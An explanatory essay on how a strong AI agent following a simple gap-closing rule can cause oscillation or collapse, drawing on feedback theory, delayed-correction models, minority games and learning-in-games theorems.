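# How a powerful agent with a simple balancing rule can destabilize the system it joins

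## What a balancing rule is, and how it can go wrong

A balancing rule is a fixed instruction to measure a gap between parties and act to reduce it. The parties can be states, firms, people or computer programs. Such rules are simple and sound harmless, and they usually are harmless when a small party follows them. For example, a pension fund that sells some of whichever asset has outgrown its planned share barely moves the market. An AI agent, a program that takes its own actions to carry out a task, could one day be strong enough to move the whole system it joins. The gap might then close for good or swing back and forth without end, or the system might break down.

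The rule has three common forms. An agent can support the weaker side, adding its own weight to whichever party has least, with the aim of making their strengths equal. It can divide a pool equally, giving each of *n* parties one *n*th. Or it can restore proportions chosen beforehand, which need not be equal. For example, a fund that plans to hold 60 percent shares and 40 percent bonds sells shares after they have risen, until the split is 60 to 40 again. All three forms are negative feedback, meaning that the action opposes the change that triggered it. The newcomer that follows any of these rules is the balancing agent, whatever its strength.

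### Two blocs and a newcomer

Suppose a balancing agent of weight 10 faces two blocs, A with strength 50 and B with strength 45. The agent always joins the weaker side, counting its own weight as part of the side it is on. It first joins B, which makes the totals 50 for A and 55 for B. A is now weaker, so the agent switches to A, and the totals become 60 to 45. B is now weaker, so the agent switches back, and the totals return to 50 to 55. The system keeps alternating between these two states in a cycle, a repeating sequence that never settles.

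An agent of weight 3 does not cause this problem. When it joins B, the totals become 50 to 48. B is still the weaker side, so the agent stays.

Bloc A originally leads bloc B by a gap *g*, and the agent has weight *w*. When the agent is with B, B leads if *w* is larger than *g*, so under the rule the agent moves to A. When it is with A, it adds to A's existing lead, so it always moves back to B. The agent therefore keeps switching if *w* is larger than *g*. If *w* equals *g*, the blocs tie when the agent is with B, and its next move depends on how the rule treats ties.

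The cycle also leaves the blocs further apart, on average, than they were before the agent joined. The gap alternates between *w* − *g* and *w* + *g*, so its average is *w*, which is larger than *g* in every case that cycles. Here the gap alternates between 5 and 15, for an average of 10, twice the original gap of 5.

Power here means the share of the system's resources or influence that one party can shift by choice. The agent in the example has rather little, 10 out of 105, far less than either bloc. Whether it cycles depends on how its weight compares with the gap between the blocs, which can be tiny. The more power it has, the more the cycling matters. If the blocs stood at 50 and 49.9, an agent of weight 0.2 would switch forever and hardly anyone would notice, but an agent of weight 40 would put each bloc ahead by about 40 in turn.

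A large enough swing can end the system. Suppose a lead of 12 lets one bloc conquer the other. A's original lead of 5 and B's lead of 5 after the agent's first move were both safe, but the second move gives A a lead of 15. A conquers B, and the system collapses, meaning that it is no longer a multi-party system. Collapse also covers cases where a shared resource runs out or one party takes everything by other means.

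### Two ways out

The agent mistakenly counts its own weight on the side it is on but not on the side it might join, so the other side always looks weaker than it would be with the agent on it. One fix is to leave the agent's own weight out of the measurement. The agent then measures A at 50 and B at 45 every time, joins B and stays there. This stops the cycle but leaves a gap, since B now leads 55 to 50.

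Another repair is to split the weight. An agent that gives 2.5 to A and 7.5 to B brings both to 52.5. In general, the agent gives (*w* + *g*)/2 to the weaker bloc and (*w* − *g*)/2 to the stronger one. This is possible whenever its weight is at least as large as the gap, which includes every case where the all-or-nothing agent would cycle. But the weight has to be divisible, and the agent has to know how large the gap is as well as which side is behind.

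Physicists have studied the same error in the minority game, a model in which many agents repeatedly choose one of two sides and those on the less crowded side win. *Exact solution of a modified El Farol's bar problem* (Marsili, Challet and Zecchina, 1999) shows that agents who neglect their own effect on the total overrate the options they are not using. They therefore miss the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing only its own.

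The error can be large. A standard measure of disorder in this game is the average squared difference between the numbers of agents on the two sides. De Martino and Marsili (2006) explain in *Statistical mechanics of socio-economic systems with heterogeneous agents* that this measure equals *N* if *N* agents toss coins, so with 100 agents the two sides typically differ by about 10. Marsili and Challet (2000) showed in *Trading behavior and excess volatility in toy markets* that agents who account for their own effect can reduce the measure to 1 or less. Agents who neglect their effect and also react strongly to past results can raise it to the order of *N*², which makes the imbalance a fixed fraction of the population, whatever its size.

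The two-bloc example also has an equilibrium. Standing with B leaves a gap of 5, while standing with A leaves a gap of 15. An agent that put all its weight on one side and aimed for a small gap would therefore have no reason to leave B, but the balancing rule makes it leave anyway. Showing that an equilibrium exists is not enough, and one also has to look at the learning dynamics, which are the rules by which parties adjust their strategies in response to past play.

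### Why the question arises for AI agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, ask whether AI agents should take a more active part in fair allocation, and sketch one way to do it. Every user gets the same amount of a virtual currency, and the users' agents bid with it for computing power, data sets or priority in a queue. The auction succeeds if it passes an "envy test", meaning that no user would prefer another's purchases and leftover currency to their own. Tomašev and colleagues concede that a more capable agent may bid better or get more out of what it buys, so equal budgets may not lead to equal results. The scheme also leaves out people who have no agent.

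Other work gives the decision to a single program. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) says that language models increasingly act as proxies for people, as autonomous agents or as central decision-makers, and that it remains unclear which notions of fairness they apply. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models as allocators. An allocator is any person, institution or program that decides how to divide a common pool. Each model assigned question-answering or mathematics tasks, one at a time, to 12 smaller models of unequal ability. Its score was the return on cost multiplied by the evenness of the distribution. Most allocators favored productivity and left the distribution very unequal, which suggests that a designer who wants a balancing agent has to build one on purpose.

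A plain balancing rule beat them all, scoring 36.46 against 30.13 for the best language model. It gave each task to the recipient that had received the fewest so far and broke ties by past return. The score rewards evenness directly, which gives such a rule an advantage. The conditions also favoured it about as much as they could. Each decision moved a single task, so no correction could be much larger than the gap it was meant to close. And because Shi and colleagues had computed every recipient's answers in advance, no recipient could change its behaviour in response to the rule.

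Real parties do respond, and many of them learn. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) treats a population of AI agents as a dynamical system, a set of quantities that change over time according to equations. Its account of cyclic behaviour starts from Q-learning, a standard method by which a program learns from rewards how good each action is. Under modest conditions, a single program using Q-learning will arrive at the best policy, but several with partly conflicting interests can cycle instead, because each is learning about a world that the others keep changing.

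Hammond and colleagues worry that a cycle can remove a property the designers relied on, though they don't think a cycle is dangerous in itself. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so bidders do best to bid what the item is worth to them. When automated bidders keep adjusting their bids, the bids may never settle at those true values, and the auction then loses the honest bidding it was designed to produce. Hammond and colleagues add that new agents joining a system can abruptly shift it from one pattern of behaviour to another. They acknowledge that most of the research behind these warnings concerns small abstract games and simple learning programs.

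Many copies of a model that follow the same rule can also act as a single powerful newcomer. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, worked out when this happens in a minority game between stronger and weaker language models. With their illustrative values, a population of 100 might contain 75 weaker agents, of which 60 percent lean the same way, so they split 45 to 30. The other 25 are stronger agents that detect the lean and take the opposite side 80 percent of the time, so they split 5 to 20. The totals are then 50 on each side. With these values, if stronger agents make up more than a quarter of the population, the side they favour becomes, on average, the more crowded one, and they start to lose. This is the two-bloc condition again, with the combined pull of the copies in place of *w* and the crowd's lean in place of *g*.

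Chong and colleagues also ran a pilot with 11 agents. A single copy of Gemini 3.1 Pro had a small and noisy advantage over the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, while six copies did worse than the weaker model. The researchers also gave each agent a private random number to help it act differently from the others. In some of the populations the copies then acted less alike, but their advantage did not return, and few of the choices followed the number. In the mathematical model, randomising at a fixed rate only postpones the reversal. The stronger agents keep an advantage at every share only if they randomise more as their share grows. The pilot was small. A control in which the shared rule ignored the crowd produced the same reversal, so the result is better evidence that identical agents act alike than that they were responding to the crowd.

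### Three ways to fail

In the two-bloc example, the rule fails by overshooting. The correction is larger than the gap, or arrives after the gap has changed, and creates a new gap on the other side. Engineers describe this with two quantities, gain and delay. Gain is the size of the correction per unit of measured gap. Delay is the time from when the gap had its measured size to when the correction takes effect.

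A balancing rule can also change the other parties' incentives, even when it doesn't overshoot. Suppose bloc A has a strength of 50 and bloc B has 45, and the agent leaves its own weight out of the measurement and gives all 10 to the weaker bloc. A then trails 50 to 55. If A cuts its own strength to 44, the agent switches sides and A leads 54 to 45. B can respond by cutting to 43, so each bloc has a reason to make itself weaker than the other. An agent that splits its weight to equalize the blocs creates a milder incentive of the same kind. If B lets its strength fall from 45 to 41, both blocs end at 50.5 instead of 52.5. B maintains 4 less strength but ends only 2 lower, and A also loses 2 despite having done nothing. Economists call it moral hazard when a party takes less care because others bear part of the loss.

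The third danger is that somebody exploits the rule's predictability. Suppose A still has its full 50 but hides 10 of it. The splitting agent now measures 40 for A and 45 for B, gives 7.5 to A and 2.5 to B, and records a balance of 47.5 each. The true totals are 57.5 and 47.5, so the agent has doubled the gap it was meant to close. Equal division has a similar weakness. Tomašev and colleagues warn of the Sybil attack, in which one party registers many fake identities to claim extra shares. If ten users divide 100 units, each gets 10. If one of them adds ten false accounts, every account gets 5 and that user gets 55 in total. Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring a credential that proves each account belongs to a different person.

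Exploiting a rule does not always require deceit. Hammond and colleagues point out that others can exploit an agent's commitment to an inflexible, cooperative course of action simply by adapting to it. Their example is the restaurant chain Red Lobster, whose offer of unlimited shrimp was later partly blamed for its bankruptcy. Responding to a rule's incentives is not sharply distinct from exploiting the rule, but the remedies differ. Better measurement would catch a bloc that hides its strength, but would not help with one that really lets its strength decline.

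The evidence on these failures comes from several fields, some more relevant than others to a single dominant AI agent. Feedback theory and the mathematics of learning in games apply to any agent that meets their assumptions, AI or not. Balance-of-power theories concern states, especially the balancer, a state whose support decides which of two rival coalitions prevails. Computer simulations and experiments with people and language models let other parties respond, though usually in small groups and simple settings. Automated systems in markets and networks most closely resemble a program that applies a fixed rule quickly. The historical record covers the longest period but is probably the least similar to the AI case, because governments seldom follow any rule exactly.

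## Feedback theory: when a correction overshoots

The simplest model of overshooting has one gap and one agent. Call the gap *x*. At each step the balancing agent measures it and removes *k* times its size, so *k* is the gain and the next gap is (1 − *k*)*x*. A negative gap means that the party that was behind is now ahead. Starting from a gap of 10, the gain alone decides what happens:

| Gain *k* | Gap at successive steps | Behaviour |
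|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | smooth decline |
| 1.5 | 10, −5, 2.5, −1.25 | shrinking oscillation |
| 2 | 10, −10, 10, −10 | permanent oscillation |
| 2.5 | 10, −15, 22.5, −33.75 | growing oscillation |

A gain of exactly 1 closes the gap in a single step. With a gain between 1 and 2, the agent overshoots every time, but the gap still disappears. At 2, each correction leaves a gap as large as the one it removed.

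Few designers would build an agent that corrects by twice the gap. Delay makes the same failure possible at gains that look reasonable. Suppose the agent's information is one step old, so that it removes *k* times the previous gap:

*x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) − *k* · *x*(*t*−1)

Whether the gap dies out depends on the solutions that multiply it by the same number *z* at every step, where *z*² − *z* + *k* = 0. When *k* is above 1/4, both values of *z* are complex numbers of size √*k*, so the gap oscillates. The swings shrink if *k* is below 1, repeat forever if *k* is 1, and grow if *k* is larger. The system is stable only for gains between 0 and 1.

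An agent that wants to remove exactly the gap it sees would naturally use a gain of 1. Suppose it sees the gap one step late, and the gap has stood at 10 for two steps. Its first correction closes the gap, but the agent still sees the old 10 and removes it a second time, which pushes the gap to −10. The gap then keeps repeating the sequence 0, −10, −10, 0, 10, 10. With this delay, the gain that settles the system fastest falls from 1 to 0.25.

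### How a newcomer tips a stable system

When several parties correct the same gap using information one step old, their gains add up. Suppose the incumbents have a total gain of 0.7. The square root of 0.7 is about 0.84, so any swings shrink by about 16 percent a step. A newcomer with a gain of 0.5 would also be stable alone. Together they have a gain of 1.2, whose square root is about 1.095, so the swings grow by about 9.5 percent a step. From a starting gap of 10, the successive peaks are 14, 19, 26 and 33. This happens even though each party's rule would pass a test in isolation and the incumbents have not changed theirs.

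*Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Itkin, 2026) proves the general version for a model in which language-model agents share claims and a checker corrects them late. When every correction lags by τ steps, the system is stable only if the total gain is below 2 sin(π/(4τ + 2)). The limit is 1 at a lag of one step, 0.62 at two and 0.28 at five. At a lag of two steps, the incumbents in the example would be unstable before anyone joined.

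The sum applies only if the newcomer is as slow as everyone else. If it acts on current information while the incumbents stay one step behind, Itkin's stability condition holds and the swings shrink by 16 percent a step, just as they did before it arrived. A fast AI agent might therefore do less harm than a slow one of equal strength. But a difference in speed can also do harm. In one of Itkin's examples, one correction is immediate and has a gain of 0.1, while another arrives two steps late and has a gain of 0.784. The swings grow by about 6 percent a step, whereas they would shrink by about 6 percent if both corrections were one step late.

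Suppose the newcomer keeps its gain of 0.5 but has only enough power to shift 1 unit per step. The swings grow until its corrections reach that limit, then continue at roughly 4 units. If it can shift 10 units per step, they continue at roughly 40. In this model, gain and delay determine whether the swings start, and the newcomer's power determines how large they become.

### Gain times delay in continuous time

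When the agent corrects continuously, *k* is a rate per unit of time. If the correction at each moment depends on the gap *d* time units earlier, the system is stable only while *k* times *d* is below π/2, about 1.57. Itkin (2026) derives this limit in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* for an institution that punishes unwanted behaviour after a delay, as a financial supervisor or content moderator might.

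A share *x* of the population is "radical", meaning that it acts with more autonomy than the institution wants. Radical behaviour brings a net benefit *a* and costs *C* when the institution punishes it. The probability of punishment, *p*, rises with the radical share, but the institution sees that share as it was Δ time units ago. The share changes according to

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*) [*a* − *C* · *p*(*x*(*t* − Δ))]

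The term in square brackets is the average advantage of being radical. The factor *x*(1 − *x*) makes change slow when nearly everyone behaves alike. This is a version of the replicator equation, a standard model in which more successful behaviour spreads.

The population is at rest when the expected punishment cancels the benefit, which happens at the share *x\** where *p*(*x\**) = *a*/*C*. Now let the share differ from *x\** by a small amount *u*. Near the resting point the equation reduces to

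d*u*/d*t* = −*b* · *u*(*t* − Δ), with *b* = *C* · *x\**(1 − *x\**) · *p*′(*x\**)

Here *p*′ is the slope of the punishment curve, and *b* is the gain. Without delay, *u* simply decays. At the edge of instability it must oscillate steadily at some frequency ω. Substituting such an oscillation gives two conditions, cos(ωΔ) = 0 and ω = *b* sin(ωΔ). The smallest delay that satisfies both has ωΔ = π/2 and ω = *b*. The critical delay is therefore

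Δ*c* = π/(2*b*)

At this point a full cycle lasts four times the delay, so each correction comes a quarter of a cycle late. The institution pushes hardest just as the deviation passes through zero, when no push is needed.

A sharper response lowers the critical delay because it raises the gain. Itkin assumes an S-shaped punishment curve with a sharpness *s*. Its slope at the resting point is *s*(*a*/*C*)(1 − *a*/*C*), which turns the formula into

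Δ*c* = π / [2*s* · *a* · *x\**(1 − *x\**)(1 − *a*/*C*)]

A sharp institution moves from tolerance to near-certain punishment over a small change in behaviour. With *a* = 2, *C* = 7, a sharpness of 10 and the curve's midpoint at a radical share of 0.72, the critical delay is about 0.47. Doubling the sharpness cuts it to about 0.25.

Beyond the critical delay, the simplified equation for *u* gives swings that grow forever. Itkin proves that in the full model their size levels off. The swings are small when the delay is just past the critical value and larger when the delay is longer. The result is a cycle, which leads to collapse if the parties cannot survive the swings.

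The same limit is tighter in a network with a very well-connected member. *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray, 2007) reviews models in which each agent keeps closing the gaps between itself and its neighbours. The delay must stay below π/(2λ), where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that describes the links. This eigenvalue tends to be high when one agent has many links. If 20 agents form a ring, each linked to two others, and every link closes gaps at a rate of 1, the limit is 0.39 time units. If a newcomer links itself to all 20, the limit falls to 0.075.

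Extra information can also destabilize a system. Olfati-Saber and colleagues describe a simulated formation of vehicles that became unstable when one vehicle began to account for its position relative to one more vehicle in the formation.

### A simulated institution that acts too late

Itkin then simulated 240 agents in six loosely linked communities of 40. At each step, every agent chose to be loyal, moderate or radical. Agents who made more radical choices earned more but lost more when punished. The institution averaged the agents' activity into an alarm level and set the probability of punishment based on the alarm level some steps earlier. In the main experiment, Itkin tested five lengths of this delay with three kinds of agent, running each combination 50 times for 500 steps.

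Fixed-policy agents chose at random with unchanging odds of 65 percent loyal, 27 percent moderate and 8 percent radical. Reactive agents followed a threshold rule based on the delayed alarm, their neighbours' behaviour and any recent punishment, and kept no memory from one step to the next. Q-learning agents learned from their rewards. The table shows the share of runs that ended in what Itkin calls "runaway":

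| Delay in steps | Fixed-policy | Reactive | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

A run is labeled "runaway" if the radicals' share passed 40 percent at some point in its second half, which doesn't mean that radicals took over. In the runs with this label, the average share over that half never exceeded 30 percent. These runs show large, bounded oscillations, as the theory predicts.

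The reactive agents give the clearest result. Without delay, all 50 runs were stable. In a finer series of tests, 90 percent of runs were still stable at a delay of two steps, but 62 percent were runaway at three. When the alarm was low, these agents became radical together. When the delayed punishment arrived, they retreated together, and the alarm fell again.

The exact rates depend on the 40 percent cutoff. At a delay of 20, the rate for reactive agents ranges from 64 percent with a 50 percent cutoff to 100 percent with a 30 percent cutoff, though the order of the three kinds of agent stays the same. The zero rate for fixed-policy agents is nearly guaranteed, because about 19 of the 240 are radical at any step and runaway requires more than 96.

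Itkin concludes that learning partly protects a population, because Q-learning agents carry a memory of past punishment. This is plausible, but those agents also acted at random 8 percent of the time, and Itkin notes elsewhere that such randomness dampens oscillations. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of memory from that of randomness. Learning also had a drawback, since only about 42 percent of the Q-learning runs were stable even without delay.

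The institution is the strong rule-follower in this simulation, so it corresponds to a dominant AI balancing agent, and the 240 agents correspond to the parties the AI would act on. The institution used the same rule throughout, but it looked perfectly safe with one population and failed almost every time with another. A developer who tested a balancing agent only against parties that never respond would see no failures, as in the column of zeros.

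Two further experiments varied the institution while it faced Q-learning agents. At a fixed delay of 15 steps, raising the sharpness from 3 to 40 increased runaway from 16 to 64 percent of runs, with the largest increase coming between sharpness 7 and 10. Itkin also let the institution learn how hard to punish while it still received the delayed alarm. Runaway fell from 32 to 20 percent, but milder oscillation rose from 32 to 40 percent. With 50 runs per condition, the drop in runaway could be due to chance.

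Evidence from language models is more limited. In Itkin's work on delayed verification, models estimated numbers while an outside program computed a delayed correction for them. In five of six models, errors varied more over time at the longer lag. But the delay was part of the program's formula, so this mainly shows that the models passed the correction on. In debates about factual questions, a longer lag had no clear effect, and answers sometimes kept changing even without a lag.

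### When delay does little harm

Some systems stay stable however long the delay. Itkin cites work by Ryota Iijima, who showed in 2012 that this holds for a whole class of models that move in steps. *Stability of evolutionarily stable strategies in discrete replicator dynamics with time delay* (Alboszta and Miękisz, 2004) compares two models of the same game. When players imitated strategies that had done well some time ago, long delays made the population oscillate. When new players were instead born to parents who had played some time ago, the population was stable at any delay. Delayed information destabilizes a system only if it enters in certain ways, so a designer has to find out which kind of system the agent is joining.

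According to *Optimal linear stability condition for scalar differential equations with distributed delay* (2014), a continuous system is stable at any delay if the immediate correction is at least as strong as the delayed one. When parties have different delays, the same paper finds that the system is stable if it would be stable with every correction arriving at the average delay, weighted by strength. The system is therefore stable if gain times delay, added up over all the parties, is below π/2. A newcomer that can't match the incumbents' timing can use this condition if it can estimate their gains and delays.

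### Remedies and their costs

A newcomer with a small enough gain will not destabilize the system, but it can still slow recovery. In the example with a one-step lag, the incumbents' gains total 0.7, so the newcomer's gain must be less than 0.3. If it is 0.2, the swings shrink by 5 percent a step, compared with 16 percent without the newcomer. To choose a safe gain, the newcomer also has to know the incumbents' total, which perhaps no one has measured.

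Corrections with a low gain are generally slow. An agent working alone with current information needs 22 steps to remove 90 percent of a gap at a gain of 0.1, but only four at a gain of 0.5. Slowness is itself a danger if the weaker party could be eliminated in the meantime. *Learning in Multi-level Stochastic games with Delayed Information* (2013) reports a related conflict in a model of learning. The adjustments that prevented instability when information was delayed were the exact opposite of those that brought the players close to the best result when there was no delay.

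Another option is a dead band, a range of gaps within which the agent does nothing. The agent of weight 10 that kept switching between two blocs would have stayed put if it had ignored gaps of up to 5. However, gaps of this size then remain, and a dead band does little against large disturbances. If the newcomer with a gain of 0.5 ignores measured gaps of up to 5, a gap that starts at 4 never triggers it, and the incumbents remove the gap alone. A gap that starts at 10 still produces peaks of 14, 19 and 26.

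Faster measurement raises the limit on total gain, from 0.62 at a lag of two steps to 1 at one step and 2 with current information. But quick readings tend to be noisier, because there is less time to average out errors. The agent's own thinking time also adds to the lag. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, treats a model's response time as one more delay in the loop. It keeps the model out of the fast loop and relies on a conventional controller underneath to guarantee stability.

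Correcting more often can destabilize a system if the agent's data don't also arrive sooner. Suppose an agent starts correcting ten times as often while its data stay as old as before. A lag of one step becomes a lag of ten, and the limit on the gain drops from 1 to about 0.15. An agent that kept its old gain would be far into the unstable range. This mistake seems easy to make with AI agents, which can often speed up their own actions more easily than the collection of data about everyone else.

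Prediction can compensate for the delay. Åström and Hägglund's chapter *Predictive Control* (2006) explains the Smith predictor, a 1957 design that subtracts the expected effect of corrections already made but not yet visible. In the newcomer example, an agent that subtracts all pending corrections, including the incumbents', behaves as if its information were current, and the swings again shrink by 16 percent a step. If it subtracts only its own corrections, the swings shrink by less than 0.1 percent a step, so the cycle is almost permanent.

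Such a predictor needs an accurate model. In one of the chapter's examples, the *Predictive Control* analysis allows an error of at most about 6 percent in the assumed delay when the delay is eight times the system's natural response time. When the delay is twice the response time, the allowance is about 25 percent. No one knows the delay for a gap between states or firms to within 6 percent.

People often leave out the subtraction altogether. In the beer game, a classroom exercise, each player manages one stage of a supply chain and orders stock that arrives later. Small changes in customer demand cause large swings in orders further up the chain. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) describes an experiment by Croson and Donohue that removed four standard business causes of these swings, such as rationing and price changes. The swings remained, partly because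 players did not fully count the goods already on their way. According to earlier studies that the paper reviews, language models that place orders make the same mistake.

*MANGO Arena* (2026) points to a different cause. Its language-model retailers placed orders whose variance was 7 to 25 times that of customer demand. In the same role, a scripted rule that orders up to a target stock level had a ratio of 6 to 7, which rose to about 41 at the top of the chain. The models' stated reasoning suggests that they tracked goods in transit, but they ordered nothing for several rounds and then a large amount. A model that can account for pending corrections may therefore still create swings for everyone upstream.

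## Learning in games: when the other parties never settle

The swings described so far came from corrections that were too large or too late. Learning can keep a system moving without either fault. When all the parties adjust to one another, they can keep adjusting forever, even if they all have accurate and current information. A game consists of the parties, the strategies open to each, and the payoff each gets from every combination of strategies. A balancing agent that joins the other parties changes the game because it changes what each of them stands to gain.

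### Shapley's game

Fictitious play is a very simple learning rule from around 1950. Each player counts how often the opponent has used each strategy, assumes the opponent will keep using them in the same proportions, and picks the strategy that would do best in response. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, the long-run frequencies converge to a Nash equilibrium. Some game theorists conjectured that this would happen in every game.

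Shapley's *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964) disproved the conjecture with a game in which two players, Row and Column, each choose 1, 2 or 3. Row gets 1 if the numbers match. Column gets 1 if its number is one below Row's, where 3 counts as one below 1. All other payoffs are 0. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each number with probability one third.

Suppose both start with 1, and a player who is indifferent stays put. Row is content, but Column would do better with 3 and switches. Row's 1 no longer matches, and once Column has played 3 more often than 1, Row follows. Column then has a reason to move to 2, and so on around a loop of six pairs:

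| Row, Column | Who gets 1 | Next change | Rounds, first lap | Rounds, second lap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | Row | Column moves to 3 | 1 | 29 |
| 1, 3 | Column | Row moves to 3 | 2 | 44 |
| 3, 3 | Row | Column moves to 2 | 4 | 66 |
| 3, 2 | Column | Row moves to 2 | 7 | 98 |
| 2, 2 | Row | Column moves to 1 | 12 | 145 |
| 2, 1 | Column | Row moves to 1 | 19 | 214 |

Each run is longer than the last because the players react to the whole record, and a longer record takes longer to outweigh. Shapley calculated that the ratio between the lengths of successive runs approaches 1.466, so each lap eventually takes about 9.9 times as long as the one before and, by its end, makes up roughly 90 percent of all play so far. The averages therefore never settle, and each number's share of a player's choices keeps swinging between about 13 and 59 percent.

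The exact payoffs hardly matter. The outcome is A when the numbers match, B when Column's number is one below Row's, and C otherwise. Shapley's general proof requires only that Row prefers A to B and B to C, while Column prefers B to A and A to C. The players agree that C is worst but disagree about whether A or B is best. Shapley suspected that fictitious play fails only in games that mix coordination and competition in this way. Such a mix fairly describes most relations between states or firms.

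The starting point matters more. Shapley had both players start with a definite choice. In *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, Ganzfried (2022) instead started a representative game of this kind from random mixed strategies, and play reached the equilibrium about a third of the time.

Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, worked out which loops are stable. A loop is stable if play from a whole range of starting points ends up following it. They draw a graph with a point for every combination of strategies and an arrow wherever one player would gain by changing alone. A loop of arrows is stable if no arrow leads out of it, as is the case for Shapley's loop. For other loops, they give a calculation that a computer can do quickly. It multiplies together the matrices for each step of the loop, and the product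 shows whether nearby play is drawn in. In Shapley's game, the main eigenvalue of this product is the growth factor of 9.9 per lap.

The answer is the same for fictitious play and for the replicator equation from the previous section, so such cycles are less likely to be a quirk of one learning rule. It also gives the designer of a balancing agent something to check in advance, if the designer knows how the parties rank the outcomes.

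### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, showed that no learning rule in a broad class always reaches equilibrium. The class consists of uncoupled dynamics, in which each player's adjustment can depend on everyone's current strategies and on the player's own payoffs, but not on the payoffs of others. They do not assume that players are rational, or even that they try to improve their payoffs.

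The theorem concerns a family of games that each have a single Nash equilibrium. If the family contains every small variation of a certain game, no uncoupled dynamic converges to the equilibrium in every game in the family. The theorem covers only dynamics in which strategies change smoothly in continuous time and the change depends only on current strategies, which excludes randomness and memory of earlier play. Convergence also requires that small displacements from the equilibrium shrink exponentially.

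One of their examples has three players with two strategies each. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In equilibrium, each player uses each strategy half the time. Player 1's equilibrium mix must leave player 3 indifferent between its two strategies, so that mix depends on player 3's payoffs. A slight change in those payoffs might move player 1 to playing one strategy 51 percent of the time while the others stay at 50. A rule that converges to equilibrium must keep player 1 at 51 percent once the players reach this new equilibrium. But player 1 doesn't know player 3's payoffs and can't tell the two games apart, so the rule must also keep player 1 at 51 percent in the original game, where the equilibrium is 50.

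The same argument applies to all three players. None of them corrects its own displacement. Every diagonal entry in the matrix that describes small deviations is therefore zero, so the eigenvalues sum to zero. Stability would require every eigenvalue to have a negative real part, which is impossible when they sum to zero.

The theorem still allows learning to work in many cases. Hart and Mas-Colell list families of games in which uncoupled rules converge, including two-player zero-sum games and games that players can solve by repeatedly discarding strategies that are always worse than another. They later found, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, that players who experiment at random and recall the last two periods can be almost certain of reaching an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, if the game has one.

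*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) dropped the restriction on information. Its theorem covers any continuous, deterministic and memoryless dynamic, even one designed by someone who knows every payoff. The proof uses a three-by-three game whose Nash equilibria form a closed loop. Because the loop has a hole and the space of all mixed strategies doesn't, a continuous flow can't draw the whole space steadily onto the loop, just as you can't press a rubber sheet onto its own rim without tearing it. Play from some starting points must therefore fail to approach the equilibria.

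This theorem is less damaging than it sounds. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) explain in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that the proof depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that the game is degenerate, meaning that numerical coincidences give some strategies more best replies than usual. Almost all games are nondegenerate. The second is a strict definition of convergence, which requires a single measure of progress to fall along every path until the path reaches an equilibrium, and to take the same value at all equilibria that are connected to one another. If convergence only requires every path to end at some equilibrium, then every game has convergent dynamics. The simplest picks one equilibrium and moves straight towards it.

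However, a player would have to find the equilibrium before taking the first step. Finding one is among the hardest problems in a class called PPAD, for which computer scientists know no fast general method. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that this difficulty is unavoidable, meaning that if players could quickly compute each step of some dynamic that converges in every game, they could quickly solve every problem in PPAD. They prove results of this kind only for particular types of dynamic. Milionis and colleagues had already extended their theorem to approximate equilibria, in which each player's payoff can fall short of its best by up to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. That version covers a set of games with positive volume, so it does not depend on exact coincidences in the payoffs.

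A similar barrier exists for games in which players choose quantities rather than pick from a list. *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Soleymani, Farina and colleagues, 2026) studies points at which no player can gain, to a first approximation, from a small change in its own choice. In one zero-sum game with quadratic payoffs, these points form a loop of six edges plus one isolated point. No continuous, deterministic learning method can both stay at each of these points once there and converge stably to the set from every starting point. Adding momentum or several other common forms of memory does not remove the barrier. The barrier does not apply to methods that use randomness, make sudden jumps, or aim for one selected equilibrium.

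The theorem about uncoupled dynamics seems the most relevant of these results to a balancing agent. States and firms rarely know one another's payoffs, whereas few real situations have equilibria that form a perfect loop.

### Why play orbits in zero-sum games

Zero-sum games are among the easiest for fictitious play, yet many common learning rules never come to rest in them. In matching pennies, Row wins 1 from Column if both show the same side of a coin and loses 1 otherwise. Let *x* be the probability that Row shows heads and *y* the probability that Column does. The replicator equation gives

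d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(4*y* − 2)

d*y*/d*t* = −*y*(1 − *y*)(4*x* − 2)

Row's direction depends only on Column's position, and Column's depends only on Row's. Row keeps moving towards heads as long as Column favours heads. By the time Column favours tails, Row is well past one half, and its own position does not pull it back.

Differentiating shows that the product *x*(1 − *x*)*y*(1 − *y*) never changes. At the equilibrium, where both probabilities are one half, it equals 0.0625. For a pair that starts at *x* = 0.8 and *y* = 0.5, it equals 0.04, so both probabilities swing between 0.2 and 0.8 forever. These swings don't depend on a delay, unlike the oscillations that feedback theory describes.

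A program that learns in steps does slightly worse. Near the equilibrium, a step size of 0.1 increases the distance by about 0.5 percent per step, which doubles it in about 140 steps. The extra-gradient method fixes this by taking a trial step first, then using the payoffs at that point to choose the actual step. With the same step size, the distance shrinks by about 0.5 percent per step. Milionis and colleagues list it as one of several methods that provably converge in zero-sum games.

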